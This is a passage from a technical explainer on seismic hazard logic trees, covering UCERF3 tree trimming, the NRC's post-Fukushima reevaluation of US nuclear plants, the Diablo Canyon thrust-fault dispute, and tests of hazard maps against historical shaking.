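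Their tornado diagram used the path with the median result as its baseline:

| Choice | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of large earthquakes | $0.76 billion | $1.33 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Ground-motion model | $1.21 billion | $1.51 billion | $0.30 billion |
| Magnitude for a given rupture area | $1.02 billion | $1.22 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Whether major faults break in fixed segments | $1.11 billion | $1.22 billion | $0.11 billion |

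The other four nodes each made a difference of $0.05 billion or less. Varying only the top three nodes left 40 paths, with an average of $1.17 billion and a relative spread of 25%, the same as the full tree's. Fixing those three and varying everything else gave a spread of only about 2%. Using another baseline swapped the second and third nodes but kept the same top three.

Porter and colleagues suggest that the slip-rate models mattered little because they differed mostly in how they divided the same slip between two faults. A lower cost near one fault would then offset a higher cost near the other. This offset would not apply to a single house beside one of those faults, so a tree trimmed for the whole state might be badly wrong for that house.

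Tornado diagrams work less well when many nodes offer a choice between named models, because these have no natural order or middle value. *Trimming a hazard logic tree with a new model-order-reduction technique* (Porter, Field and Milner, 2017) introduced a method based on the whole distribution of losses. It reduced the time-dependent version of UCERF3 from 57,600 paths to 60, again for average yearly losses.

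In 2024, Porter, Milner and Field applied the method to rare losses in *Trimming the UCERF3-TD Logic Tree*, with a widening node that brought the total to 172,800 paths. The buildings were similar to those covered by the state's largest earthquake insurer. Their computer program tries fixing every node at each of its branches and keeps the change that disturbs the distribution of losses least. It repeats this until any further change would fail a statistical test or move the mean or the relative spread by more than 5%. The size of the trimmed tree depends on how rare a loss the insurer wants to know about:

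| Annual chance of a larger loss | Nodes left, of 11 | Paths left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 600 |
| 1 in 250 | 2 | 15 |
| 1 in 400 | 3 | 60 |
| 1 in 550 | 2 | 15 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 3 | 60 |

The numbers go up and down with no clear pattern, which suggests that some nodes are close to the cutoff. The branch to keep can also change. The program could always fix the fault model, but it sometimes kept one version and sometimes the other. It could never remove the widening node, although Porter and colleagues suspect that this node is badly formulated and has more influence than it should.

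They recommend the 1-in-250 tree for general use. It cuts a 24-hour supercomputer calculation to moments, but for an insurer interested in the 1-in-100 loss, it omits three nodes that the program had kept for that loss.

The statistical test is also weaker than it sounds. It allows a gap between the full and trimmed cumulative distributions of up to:

1.63 × √(1/z + 1/Z)

where z and Z are the numbers of paths in the trimmed and full trees. With 15 paths, the limit is 0.42. The full tree could give a 50% chance that the 1-in-250 loss is below some amount, and the trimmed tree could put that chance at 10% and still pass. The actual gaps may be much smaller, since the program looks for the smallest one, but most of the protection comes from the 5% limits on the mean and spread.

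The tree left out some important effects. Porter and colleagues point out that large aftershocks, for example, can affect average yearly losses more than all the uncertainties they studied.

### Moving the mean or widening the spread

A node can widen the spread of the hazard curves without changing their mean. If two equally weighted branches multiply the middle frequency by 0.5 and 1.5, the mean is the same as with the middle branch alone. A correction to the earthquake catalogue that raised every rate by 30% would raise the mean by 30% but leave the ratios between the curves unchanged. A chart of variance shares would show the effect of the node but not that of the correction.

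It is therefore worth testing several outputs. In *Sensitivity analysis of parameters for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment of western Liguria*, Barani, Spallarossa and colleagues examined the 16th and 84th percentiles as well as the mean for six sites in north-western Italy.

The nine-path example shows what can go wrong if an analyst checks only one or two outputs. The table gives the frequency of exceeding 0.3 g for the full tree and for two trimmed versions:

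| Tree | Mean | 5th percentile | 85th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine paths | 0.00078 | 0.0001 | 0.0012 | 0.0040 |
| Ground motion fixed at model B | 0.00069 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Rate fixed at 0.02 a year | 0.00068 | 0.0002 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

Fixing the ground-motion model removes 73% of the variance of the logarithm, while fixing the rate removes only 27%. An analyst who looked only at the mean would miss this difference, because fixing either node lowers the mean by 12% or 13%. Checking the 85th percentile as well would mislead the analyst further, because the tree with the ground-motion model fixed reproduces it exactly, even though that tree's 95th percentile is less than a third of the correct value.

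Similarly, a node that looks minor on a hazard curve may be important to an insurer, because damage rises faster than shaking. In the 2012 study, one ground-motion model predicted shaking 20–30% stronger than another at the magnitudes and distances that mattered most, and the resulting repair costs were about 75% higher.

### Managing very large trees

The NRC discourages trimming the logic tree. It describes two common shortcuts: "pruning", which removes branches with little influence and gives their weight to others, and "pinching", which here means merging branches with similar effects. Both can leave experts responsible for a model they did not build, although the SSHAC process requires them to take ownership of the model. If the tree has to be made smaller, the NRC wants the TI team to propose how.

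It also warns against dropping a node because it seems unimportant by itself. The team should first check the node at all relevant vibration frequencies and remember that several minor nodes may together have a noticeable effect. The team also shouldn't use early results to justify cutting off part of a distribution, since those results are meant to show where more work is needed.

Large trees create more opportunities for programming errors, and their long calculations limit the number of sensitivity tests that the team and its reviewers can run. The NRC prefers to address these problems with more checking and more computing power.

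Analysts can also replace part of the tree with a smaller set of branches that represents the same distribution of earthquake rates or shaking. This keeps the intended uncertainty, but they cannot be sure the fractiles are right without running the full tree at least once. If the replacement merges two nodes, analysts can no longer test them separately.

It may be better to simplify the calculation than to change the logic tree. For example, averaging over the possible depths of each earthquake may make almost no difference for a source zone several tens of kilometres from the site. The NRC advises testing the effect first and omitting the averaging for that zone if the effect is negligible.

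## US nuclear plants after Fukushima

Engineers designed most American reactors before logic trees existed. In March 2012, the NRC asked the owners of operating plants to recalculate their seismic hazard with current methods and compare the result with the earthquake each plant was designed to withstand. It later excused plants that were closing down.

In March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake and a 14-metre tsunami caused the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The NRC set up a task force that month, and Recommendation 2.1 of its report led to the request. The NRC was already worried about earthquake hazard before the accident. NRC's *Seismic Hazard Evaluations for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) recounts that companies that wanted to build new reactors had submitted updated models of the earthquakes around Charleston and New Madrid. The staff realised that the hazard at some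 existing plants might also be higher than their designers had assumed. They opened a formal review in 2005, according to EPRI's *Seismic Evaluation Guidance* (2012), and finished a risk assessment seven months before the accident.

### Shared models in the east, separate studies in the west

The review covered 60 sites in the central and eastern states and three in the west, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates earthquake risk analysis schedule*. The eastern sites shared two regional models, the Level 3 model of earthquake sources described earlier and a 2013 EPRI model of ground motion. The EPRI model updated an older Level 3 study through a smaller Level 2 study. It has 12 equations for median shaking, divided into four groups of three equations that take a similar approach.

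The NRC gave the industry six extra months to finish the ground-motion update, which moved the deadline for the eastern plants to March 2014. Each company then mainly had to work out how the soil and rock beneath its own plant would change the shaking.

The owners of the three western sites, Columbia in Washington State, Diablo Canyon in California and Palo Verde in Arizona, could not use these models. They had to develop their own source and ground-motion models through Level 3 studies and submit the results by March 2015.

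### The Hanford study

Columbia stands inside the Hanford Site, where the US Department of Energy has several nuclear facilities spread over 1,518 square kilometres. *An Application of the SSHAC Level 3 Process* (Coppersmith, Bommer and colleagues, 2013) explains that the department reviews its hazard studies every ten years and had found its 1996 study inadequate. The department had already planned a Level 3 study when Energy Northwest, which owns Columbia, agreed to co-sponsor it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran the project.

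One TI team built the source model and another the ground-motion model, while a PPRP followed the work and commented in writing after the workshops. The project started in April 2012 and had three workshops:

- July 2012: the most important issues and the available data
- December 2012: rival models and interpretations
- November 2013: feedback from preliminary hazard calculations

The teams also planned four working meetings. The schedule allowed about 28 months from the first meeting to the final report, which the laboratory published in 2014.

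After the first workshop, the teams chose which new data to collect by weighing how much uncertainty each activity might remove against its cost and duration. A central question was whether the faults beneath the ridges of the Yakima Fold Belt could still produce earthquakes. Geologists concentrated on Rattlesnake Mountain, the largest and closest of these folds. Seismologists recalculated the locations of past earthquakes, and engineers measured how fast waves travel through the ground at recording stations.

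Geologists normally use young sediment to estimate how often large earthquakes occur. This was difficult at Hanford because enormous floods between about 14,000 and 30,000 years ago removed around half of the sediment above the basalt.

The final source model includes the local faults, the Cascadia subduction zone and area sources. The study calculated shaking at the top of a deep layer of basalt, and each facility then added the effect of the ground above the basalt at its own site. The department and Energy Northwest could therefore share the expensive part of the work even though their buildings stand on different ground.

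The new shaking estimate for Columbia exceeded the plant's original design by enough that the NRC required a full risk assessment. The original design used a peak acceleration of 0.25 g, which the plant's owner had associated with an earthquake larger than any known east of the Cascades in Washington or Oregon. Written records there are short, so that comparison offers little reassurance.

### Comparing the new shaking with the old design

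Engineers make this comparison with response spectra. A response spectrum is a curve showing how strongly an earthquake would shake structures that vibrate at different frequencies. The curve for the original design is called the safe shutdown earthquake, because the plant must be able to shut down safely after shaking of that strength. The new curve is the ground motion response spectrum. Following the method in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.208, analysts calculate it at each vibration frequency as:

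new spectrum = S₁ × max[1, 0.6 × (S₂/S₁)^0.8]

S₁ is the shaking with a mean annual frequency of exceedance of 1 in 10,000, and S₂ is the shaking at 1 in 100,000. If S₁ is 0.20 g and S₂ is 0.45 g at a given vibration frequency, the new spectrum is 0.23 g at that frequency, about 50% higher than a plant's design value of 0.15 g.

The comparison concentrates on vibrations of 1 to 10 cycles a second (hertz, or Hz), which have the greatest potential to affect important equipment and structures. NRC's *Screening and Prioritization Results* (2014) sets out the main outcomes:

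| Result of the comparison | What the owner had to do |
|---|---|
| New spectrum below the design from 1 to 10 Hz | No full risk evaluation |
| Above the design only beyond 10 Hz | Check parts sensitive to fast vibration, such as electrical relays |
| Above the design only below 2.5 Hz, at a low-hazard site | Check parts sensitive to slow vibration, such as water tanks |
| Above the design from 1 to 10 Hz, but below a strength shown in an acceptable 1990s study | No full risk evaluation, but check the spent fuel pool |
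| Above the design from 1 to 10 Hz in other cases | Check key cooling equipment quickly, then usually do a full risk evaluation |

For the quick check, owners assumed that the plant had lost all alternating-current power and its normal means of removing heat. They then had to show that enough equipment to cool the core would survive shaking above the design level, up to twice that level. Eastern plants had until the end of 2014 to do this.

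A full seismic risk assessment takes much longer. In it, analysts use the hazard curve and the strength of each important part of the plant to calculate how often earthquakes would damage the reactor core.

The NRC let plants keep running in the meantime. EPRI had estimated that seismic risk across the fleet had not increased overall, and NRC staff found EPRI's estimates consistent with their own from 2010. Risk could still have increased at individual plants, so the NRC needed to screen each site.

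### From 63 sites to 15 full assessments

The NRC initially listed 33 sites for full risk assessments. The list left out plants whose new spectrum exceeded their design only at high frequencies, by a trivial amount or by less than their demonstrated strength. Palo Verde was not on the list, but Diablo Canyon was, because PG&E's *2015 seismic hazard reevaluation report* (2015) put the plant's new spectrum above the comparison earthquake between 1 and 10 Hz.

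In October 2015, the NRC removed 13 sites from the list. According to the NRC's *Final Determination of Licensee Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2015), the staff first considered how far the new spectrum exceeded the design spectrum and how high it peaked. If neither was significant, they considered a rough estimate of how often earthquakes would damage the core, along with how well that type of containment building would hold up. The NRC kept a site on the list if any of these looked significant, but its explanation gave no numerical cutoff for "significant", so the decisions are hard for an outsider to reproduce.

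The NRC's 2021 list of completed assessments includes 15 of the remaining 20 sites. The other five are Catawba, Indian Point, McGuire, Palisades and Pilgrim. In 2019, the NRC counted three sites that had postponed their submissions, or asked to, until after their reactors' planned shutdown dates.

The 2021 report covers the hazard calculations, so it does not show how much stronger the plants became. Owners could reinforce equipment after the quick check, and the NRC could require further changes, including a new design basis, after a full assessment. In a similar review in the 1990s, almost all owners reported finding no seismic vulnerabilities, yet improvements were proposed at 70% of plants, according to EPRI's guidance. Counting only which plants passed or failed would therefore miss much of the practical effect of such a review.

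### What the NRC's own calculations could check

While the eastern companies were preparing their reports, the NRC's staff built their own model of the ground beneath each site and calculated the hazard. In 2014, they provisionally screened in several plants, including Clinton and Fort Calhoun, until they could resolve questions about the submissions. One possible reason for doing so was a difference between the staff's spectrum and the company's. The staff later refined their calculations with more geological data, but the NRC says the results did not differ significantly from the initial ones and did not change any screening decision.

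This was a useful check on the companies' arithmetic and their descriptions of the ground, but the staff used the same regional source and ground-motion models as the companies. If those models had underestimated the shaking, both sets of results would still have agreed but been too low.

In the west, the staff also examined the new source and ground-motion models. For Diablo Canyon, they recalculated the hazard from individual faults and built a three-dimensional rock model with about 151 million data points. Their model resembled the one from PG&E, the plant's owner, so they used PG&E's rock profiles for the next step and got closely matching results. But the two rock models were not fully independent, because both relied on the same survey data.

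The staff's work did reveal problems in the industry guidance that plants had followed. One concerned the speed of waves through the ground, which analysts represented with a central profile and two outer ones. The outer profiles multiply the central speed by:

exp(±1.28σ)

The guidance recommended values of σ such as 0.35 or 0.50 where data were limited, while the staff typically used 0.15 or 0.20. A larger σ spreads the peaks in amplification further apart, because a soil layer amplifies shaking most near a frequency that depends on the wave speed. For a uniform layer 30 metres thick with a central speed of 300 metres a second, that frequency is about 2.5 Hz. With σ = 0.35, it is about 1.6 Hz in the slower outer profile and 3.9 Hz in the faster one. Averaging three peaks this far apart flattens them, so the result can understate the strong shaking that any one profile would produce at its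 own peak.

Another problem was that the guidance capped kappa, a measure of how much high-frequency shaking the ground removes, at 0.04 seconds, which was too low for sites on very deep soil. Researchers later estimated a kappa of about 0.16 seconds near the Gulf Coast, where the sediments are around 12 km thick. The cap therefore led to overestimates of high-frequency shaking at these sites. Although this error was on the cautious side, it shows that one shared assumption could affect a whole group of plants.

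### Updates since the review

The NRC now collects new hazard information continuously instead of waiting for another major review. Its template for updated site reports uses NGA-East and represents earthquakes in the background zones as ruptures with a size and direction, whereas the 2021 calculations treated them as points.

The template also draws on a Level 2 study of how the ground at a site changes the shaking. In *Documentation Report for SSHAC level 2*, Rodriguez-Marek, Rathje and colleagues (2021) point out that analysts had often done this part of the calculation outside the SSHAC process. They tested a fuller logic tree at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and at Garner Valley in California. At both, the uncertainty in parts of the site calculation was at least as large as in the source and ground-motion models.

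This result matters for the eastern plants because the soil and rock calculation was the part each company did itself. Many older plants had surveyed only the upper layers that support their foundations, and none of the eastern plants had earthquake recordings from its own site.

Rodriguez-Marek and colleagues also found that three ground profiles can understate the uncertainty, because profiles that predict different amplification at most vibration periods may agree where their curves cross, as published ground-motion models do when they pinch. The NRC's template therefore sets a minimum standard deviation of 0.15 in natural logarithms. Its tree for the ground beneath a site has more than 200 paths. The staff reduce these to seven branches and spread the branches apart if they are too close together.

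### The case for sharing models

Sharing the regional models saved a great deal of work. Sixty separate Level 3 studies would each have needed their own teams, workshops and reviewers, and many of the people would probably have come from the same small group of experts. The NRC could also review each model once and start its own calculations before the companies' reports arrived.

Shared models also made results for different plants easier to compare. In the 1980s, two neighbouring plants could get different hazard estimates because their owners had used different studies. When both plants use the same models, a difference mostly reflects the ground beneath them and their distance from earthquake sources.

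The drawback is that errors no longer cancel out across sites. Suppose the true frequency of damaging shaking at each of 60 equally hazardous sites is equally likely to be half the estimate or 1.5 times it. If the errors are independent, the total across all sites is typically off by about 6%. If every site shares the same error, the total is off by 50%, and the NRC's screening would be either too lenient at every site or too strict at every site.

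The way the NRC applied the source model added to this risk. Companies licensing a new reactor must add local sources, but plant owners in the review after Fukushima could use the model as published. The NRC and the industry had agreed to this, partly because the model was so recent. This was reasonable for a quick first screening, but if the model lacked a fault near a plant, both the owner's calculation and the NRC staff's would have missed it. A plant that screened out on that basis did not go on to a full risk assessment. The NRC says future reviews will need to consider updates to the sources.

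A separate study for each site can still miss or misdescribe a fault, as the challenge to Diablo Canyon's study shows, but the mistake affects only that site. Even so, sharing models seems better for 60 plants in a region with few identified faults, provided each owner also searches for local sources. Sharing also makes known errors easier to correct, because a better regional model can replace the old one at every site.

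## The Diablo Canyon dispute over a thrust fault

PG&E's Level 3 study for Diablo Canyon, one of the western plants reviewed after Fukushima, ran from June 2011 to March 2015. At the second workshop, in November 2012, the geophysicist Peter Bird of the University of California, Los Angeles, presented his estimates of how fast the region's crust is deforming. He later complained that the team had used his results for horizontal sliding on faults but left out those for compression.

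In March 2024, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local campaign group, and two environmental organisations petitioned the NRC to close the plant immediately. Their expert witness, Bird, estimated that earthquakes would damage a reactor core 0.0014 times a year, or once in 715 years. PG&E's estimate was 0.00003, or once in about 33,000 years. The NRC denied the petition in June 2025.

### Agreement about the uplift, disagreement about the faults

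The plant stands on the southwestern slope of the Irish Hills. The NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2025) names four faults that cause most of the hazard in PG&E's study. Two, the Hosgri and the Shoreline, are nearly vertical strike-slip faults, whose sides slide past each other horizontally. The other two, the Los Osos and the San Luis Bay, border the hills and are reverse faults, where one side rides up over the other. A thrust fault is a reverse fault that slopes at 45° or less. The ground above a thrust fault shakes especially hard because the rupture passes underneath it.

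PG&E's team modelled the hills as a rigid block rising between the two reverse faults. Old shorelines on the hillsides show that the hills are rising by 0.1 to 0.2 mm a year, and Bird accepts the 0.2 figure. The two sides disagree about how much slip on thrust faults this uplift requires. In PG&E's model, the Los Osos fault slips 0.2 to 0.4 mm a year and the San Luis Bay fault slips 0.1 to 0.3. Bird's total for thrust-fault slip is 2.0 to 2.8 mm a year.

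### Bird's case for faster thrusting

In *High Seismic Hazard and Risk at Diablo Canyon Power Plant*, Bird (2024) argues that the hills cannot be a rigid block because they are folded. Rock layers in the middle of the hills tilt at about 45°, and he dates the folding to the last five or six million years. He infers that thrust faults are active inside the hills as well as at their edges. These faults would be "blind", meaning they do not reach the surface, where geologists could map them. He also proposes a thrust along the coast that slopes down beneath the plant.

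His next argument concerns the slope, or dip, of the faults. In a simple theory of friction, a new thrust in uniform rock forms at an angle of:

dip = ½ arctan(1/f)

where f is the friction coefficient of the rock. Laboratory tests give about 0.85, and the dip is then 25°. According to Bird, PG&E's tree put 70% of the weight for the Los Osos fault on dips of 50° and 80°.

A gently dipping fault has to slip further than a steep one to raise the ground by the same amount, and it has a larger area within the depth range where earthquakes occur. Each effect is proportional to 1/sin(dip), so the fault's total capacity to produce earthquakes is proportional to 1/sin²(dip). A 25° fault has 3.3 times the capacity of a 50° fault and 5.4 times that of an 80° fault. Bird calls dips of 50° and 80° mechanically impossible. That seems too strong, because the mechanical argument applies to new faults, and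 an old fault that is weaker than the surrounding rock may keep slipping at a steeper angle.

His third argument uses satellite positioning. In a computer model he helped develop, the crust across the hills shortens by about 2 mm a year. Measured rates vary, with a station at the plant moving towards one on the far side of the hills by 1.1 mm a year and another on the coast nearby moving towards that same far station by 2.4 mm a year.

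Bird turns this evidence into three estimates of the total slip rate on thrust faults:

| Evidence | Calculation | Slip, mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift of the hills | 0.2 × 6 / sin 25° | 2.8 |
| Vertical offset of a rock layer over 5 million years | 2 × (0.32 to 0.44) / sin 25° | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Shortening from satellite positioning | 2.0 / cos 25° | 2.2 |

The factor of 6 in the first row comes from the idea that the crust floats on the denser mantle, as an iceberg floats in water. For the hills to rise by 1 mm, the crust would have to thicken by about 6 mm, mostly downwards. The factor of 2 in the second row comes from assuming that the faults on both sides of the hills have slipped equally.

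The three methods, which Bird describes as independent, all assume a 25° dip. With a 45° dip, the estimates would be 1.7, 0.9 to 1.2, and 2.8 mm a year, which agree much less closely.

### From slip to core damage

To convert the slip rate into an earthquake rate, Bird used the magnitude 7.5 thrust earthquake that struck Japan's Noto Peninsula on 1 January 2024. The fault slipped about 2 metres on average, and five instruments up to 42 km from the rupture recorded peak accelerations of 1.0 to 2.3 g. If faults under the Irish Hills slip 2.8 mm a year and release that slip in similar earthquakes, one will occur about every 715 years (2,000 mm divided by 2.8 mm a year).

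In *Opening Testimony of Dr. Peter Bird* (2024), Bird assumes that every such earthquake would damage the core. This gives a core damage frequency of 1/715, or 0.0014 a year, and a 2.8% chance over a 20-year licence extension. For his other two methods, he uses slip rates of about 2.0 and 2.2 mm a year, which give frequencies of 0.0010 and 0.0011 a year.

That assumption is probably the weakest step. Bird reads PG&E's risk assessment as giving about a 6% chance of core damage at a peak acceleration of 1.0 g, 73% at 1.5 g and more than 98% at 2.3 g. Multiplying these chances by his earthquake rate gives:

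- at 1.0 g, 0.00008 a year, about three times PG&E's estimate
- at 1.5 g, 0.0010 a year, about 34 times
- at 2.3 g, 0.0014 a year, about 47 times

The five recordings were also the five strongest, so they are not a fair sample of the shaking a plant near such a fault would experience. Bird acknowledges that the choice of recordings is critical and says independent experts should settle it in a new study.

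### What the NRC answered well

The NRC rejected the claim that PG&E had neglected thrust faults. PG&E's logic tree has three alternative fault geometries for the uplift of the hills. One of them treats the San Luis Bay fault as a thrust with a 45° dip and includes some of Bird's ideas. The model also has a background zone in which 18 virtual faults, each 50 km long, represent undiscovered faults. These can produce earthquakes up to magnitude 7.1, including thrust earthquakes on planes dipping at 35°. The ground-motion model includes the extra shaking above a sloping fault, which the petitioners had said was missing.

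The NRC's reply about uplift is strong. Bird took unusually weak gravity over the hills as evidence of a thick, light root beneath them, which supports his factor of 6. In a peer-reviewed study, Langenheim and colleagues instead attributed the weak gravity to light sedimentary rock near the surface. Bird suggested that their gravity map was already corrected for the light rock, but the NRC points out that the correction used a single, higher density for the whole crust. The crust there is also stiff enough to hold up small hills without a deep root directly below them.

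The NRC also doubted that surveys could have missed the proposed coastal thrust, which would have to be 70 to 100 km long to produce a magnitude 7.5 earthquake. Bird replied that his total did not depend on this fault, because several smaller thrusts could share the slip. That is possible, but shorter faults usually produce smaller earthquakes. He could then no longer assume that all the slip occurs in magnitude 7.5 earthquakes, which weakens the comparison with Noto.

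The NRC cited landform studies that suggest folding stopped or slowed greatly within the last half million years. Bird thinks older rocks are still a reliable guide to present movement, because his statistical study of faults in the western United States found that offsets up to three million years old were as relevant as younger ones. For a single range of hills, however, direct evidence of recent movement seems more useful than a regional average.

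### What it left open

The NRC's case is weaker on how fast the thrusts slip. A logic tree can include a thrust fault and still give it too low a rate. PG&E based the rate of earthquakes in its background zone on the regional catalogue, which can miss faults with few recorded earthquakes. Bird wanted to base the rate on the deformation of the crust. The NRC answered correctly that using the catalogue was standard practice, but this does not address whether the catalogue misses such faults.

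Bird also wanted a maximum magnitude above 8 for the zone. The NRC replied that other parts of the model already include earthquakes that large. In its example, an earthquake of up to magnitude 8.0 on the Hosgri fault also breaks the San Luis Bay fault, but the San Luis Bay part is only magnitude 6.4. Most of that earthquake is therefore horizontal sliding, not the thrusting that worries Bird.

The satellite evidence also remains unsettled. The NRC objected that Bird's model had a coarse grid near the plant, which Bird (2024) acknowledges in *Correcting 4 False Assumptions in PG&E's Seismic Source Characterization*. The NRC also said that he had assigned all the shortening to one thrust, though other known faults could account for some of it. Those are good reasons to doubt the figure of 2 mm a year, but they do not show that PG&E's much lower slip rates are right.

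Bird's computer model, NeoKinema, also supplied slip rates for UCERF3. PG&E later explained that its team did not think his methods for earthquakes away from known faults were mature enough to use. UCERF3 left out that part of his work too. The NRC noted that newer satellite-based models, including one by Bird and a colleague, broadly agree with PG&E's slip rates on the main faults. This comparison could not reveal slip on faults missing from PG&E's model.

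Some of the NRC's objections to the Noto comparison are stronger than others. It pointed out that the plates there converge much faster and that the area around Diablo Canyon has had only two recorded earthquakes of about magnitude 5, in 1913 and 1916. But Bird took only the size and shaking of the earthquake from Noto, and calculated its frequency from slip in California. If large earthquakes happen at random once every 715 years on average, there is an 87% chance of none in any given century, so their absence from the record is weak evidence against his rate.

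The NRC also cited the review panel's closure letter, its written verdict at the end of the study, which said that the source model appropriately represented the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. The letter is useful evidence that the team considered rival views in 2015, but it cannot show whether the panel and the team both underestimated the thrusts. It also predates Bird's calculation from the Noto earthquake.

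The NRC observed that Bird's final frequency estimate was about 47 times PG&E's and called it "not credible". It had decided that there was too little evidence for faster or more gently dipping thrusts, and it did not recalculate the risk with them. Doing so would have shown how much the risk estimate depended on that judgment.

The decision also wrongly says that PG&E followed the NRC's updated SSHAC guidelines. Those came out in October 2018, more than three years after PG&E finished the study, so the team must have used earlier guidance. The mistake does not affect the geology, but the NRC should have cited the right version because it relied heavily on the SSHAC process to defend the model.

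### The difference between zero and 2%

Calling Bird's estimate "not credible" amounts to giving it a weight of zero. This is consistent with the rule that a team should leave out indefensible models instead of giving them a token weight. A simple calculation, which comes from neither side, shows how much the rule matters here. Suppose the two estimates of core damage were the only branches of a tree, and Bird's had weight w. The mean would be:

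mean = (1 − w) × 0.00003 + w × 0.0014

| Weight on Bird's estimate | Mean frequency of core damage, a year | Multiple of PG&E's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000030 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.000044 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 0.000057 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 0.000099 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 0.000167 | 5.6 |

A weight of 2.2% on Bird's estimate would double the mean. Someone who is 95% sure that Bird is wrong, and gives his estimate the other 5%, should therefore more than triple the estimated risk. Few experts could say with confidence whether a disputed geological argument deserves 1% or 5%. The median would stay at PG&E's estimate for any weight below one half.

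A team that rejects Bird's full estimate could still drop only the disputed factor of 6 and keep the 25° dip. The slip rate is then 0.2/sin 25° = 0.47 mm a year, and an earthquake with 2 metres of slip happens about once in 4,200 years. If every such earthquake damages the core, the core damage frequency is 0.00024 a year, eight times PG&E's estimate, and giving this model a weight of about 14% doubles the mean. A more realistic chance of core damage would lower the frequency further.

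A moderate version like this seems much easier to defend than an estimate of once in 715 years. If PG&E's logic tree already includes something close to it, the NRC could have settled much of the argument by publishing the relevant branches, their weights and their effect on the risk.

### The reviews in California

On 23 July 2025, the NRC's commissioners declined to review the decision, according to San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace's *NRC final decisions refuse to grapple with serious seismic risk* (2025). By then, the Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee, a state body, had hired its own experts to assess Bird's claims. The experts were Thomas Jordan, Scott Marshall and Michael Oskin, and they were still working in October 2025, according to a meeting notice from San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace (2025).

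The campaigners say these experts agree with Bird that an active thrust fault lies directly under the plant. They also say PG&E gave a model of this kind a weight of only about 10%, and that the model's fault had too steep a dip and too low a slip rate. Some caution is warranted because these claims come from one side of the dispute and the campaigners' account has changed. Two weeks earlier, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace (2025) had said it was PG&E that acknowledged the fault.

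Even if everyone agrees that the fault exists, its slip rate affects the mean core damage frequency more than its inclusion in the logic tree does. A branch with a 10% weight would leave the mean unchanged if it used PG&E's core damage frequency, but would raise it more than fivefold if it used Bird's.

A separate state panel has focused on the Hosgri fault. PG&E updated its hazard study between June 2023 and January 2024. PG&E (2025) says the update followed the practices of a Level 1 study, the least demanding kind. Seitz, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Review of the PG&E "Updated Seismic Assessment, February 2024"*, call the Hosgri the plant's primary earthquake source and note that PG&E had raised its slip rate.

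In February 2026, the Independent Peer Review Panel (2026) repeated its view that 2.6 mm a year was the best value for the Hosgri fault's slip rate, and that PG&E should greatly reduce the weight on poorly dated sites or reject them. The 2015 model used 1 to 2 mm a year. Moving from the middle of that range to 2.6 would raise the rate of Hosgri earthquakes by about 70% if their sizes stayed the same. That change is much smaller than the one Bird proposes, but measurements support it and everyone accepts that the fault exists.

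## Checking hazard estimates against evidence

No quantitative test can prove that a study represents the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations, so confidence that it does has to come from how faithfully the team followed the SSHAC process and whether the peer reviewers endorsed its work. The NRC calls this confidence "regulatory assurance". Even with that assurance, a study's hazard estimate can be wrong if the whole technical community has missed something.

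*How well should probabilistic seismic hazard maps work?* distinguishes verification, checking that the software carries out the method correctly, from validation, checking the forecasts against actual shaking. The NRC staff's recalculations for the eastern plants were mostly verification because they used the same regional models as the companies, whereas validation needs evidence from outside the study.

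### Too few exceedances to count

Suppose sixty independent sites each have an estimated 1-in-10,000 annual chance of exceeding some level of shaking. Over 50 years, we would expect 60 × 50 × 0.0001 = 0.3 exceedances in total. If the expected number is n, the chance of seeing none is e^(−n):

| True rate compared with the estimate | Expected exceedances | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.3 | 74% |
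| Twice as high | 0.6 | 55% |
| Five times as high | 1.5 | 22% |
| Ten times as high | 3.0 | 5% |

Half a century without an exceedance would therefore be unsurprising even if the studies had underestimated the hazard fivefold. Someone who initially gave such an underestimate a 5% probability, and otherwise trusted the estimates, would still give it about 1.6% after those 50 years.

Real sites provide less evidence than this, because one earthquake can shake several of them. Pooling sites also tests only the average. If the estimate were five times too low at one site and right at the other 59, the expected number of exceedances would rise from 0.30 to 0.32, a difference too small to detect in any record.

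Tasan (2014) calls it "strictly impossible" to validate the full hazard curve at a single site, but partial tests are possible at lower levels of shaking, which are exceeded more often.

### Records of weaker shaking

The usual partial test compares a hazard map with past shaking at many places. If the map shows the shaking with a return period of T years, the fraction of sites that should exceed it in t years is:

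p = 1 − exp(−t/T)

In *Do PSHA Maps Overpredict or Are There Shaking Deficits*, Salditch, Stein and Gallahue (2021) applied this test to the 2018 USGS model for California. They used 162 years of seismic intensities, which grade shaking by its effects on people and buildings, and reinterpreted the old reports consistently. Over that period, shaking should exceed the mapped level at about 29% of sites for a 475-year map and 6% for a 2,475-year map. They also compared the mapped and observed shaking at every site. The maps appeared to predict too much shaking, even after allowing for the length of the record.

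Researchers have proposed three explanations for why hazard models predict stronger shaking than California's historical records show: the recorded intensities are too low, the state has had an unusually quiet period, or the models have the wrong earthquake rates or ground motion. Similar results from Italy, Japan and Nepal make a quiet period less convincing as the whole explanation, although the historical data could be biased in the same way in each country. In other tests, however, an earlier US model significantly underestimated the historical rate of shaking at towns and cities in southern California and across the country.

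Quiet periods are hard to rule out because exceedances at different sites are not independent. Suppose the shaking at 100 sites exceeds the mapped levels only in a large earthquake that affects all of them and occurs once every 475 years on average. Over 162 years, there is a 71% chance that no site has an exceedance and a 29% chance that all of them do. If the sites were independent, the number with an exceedance would almost always be between 20 and 38. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would therefore reject a correct map in either case.

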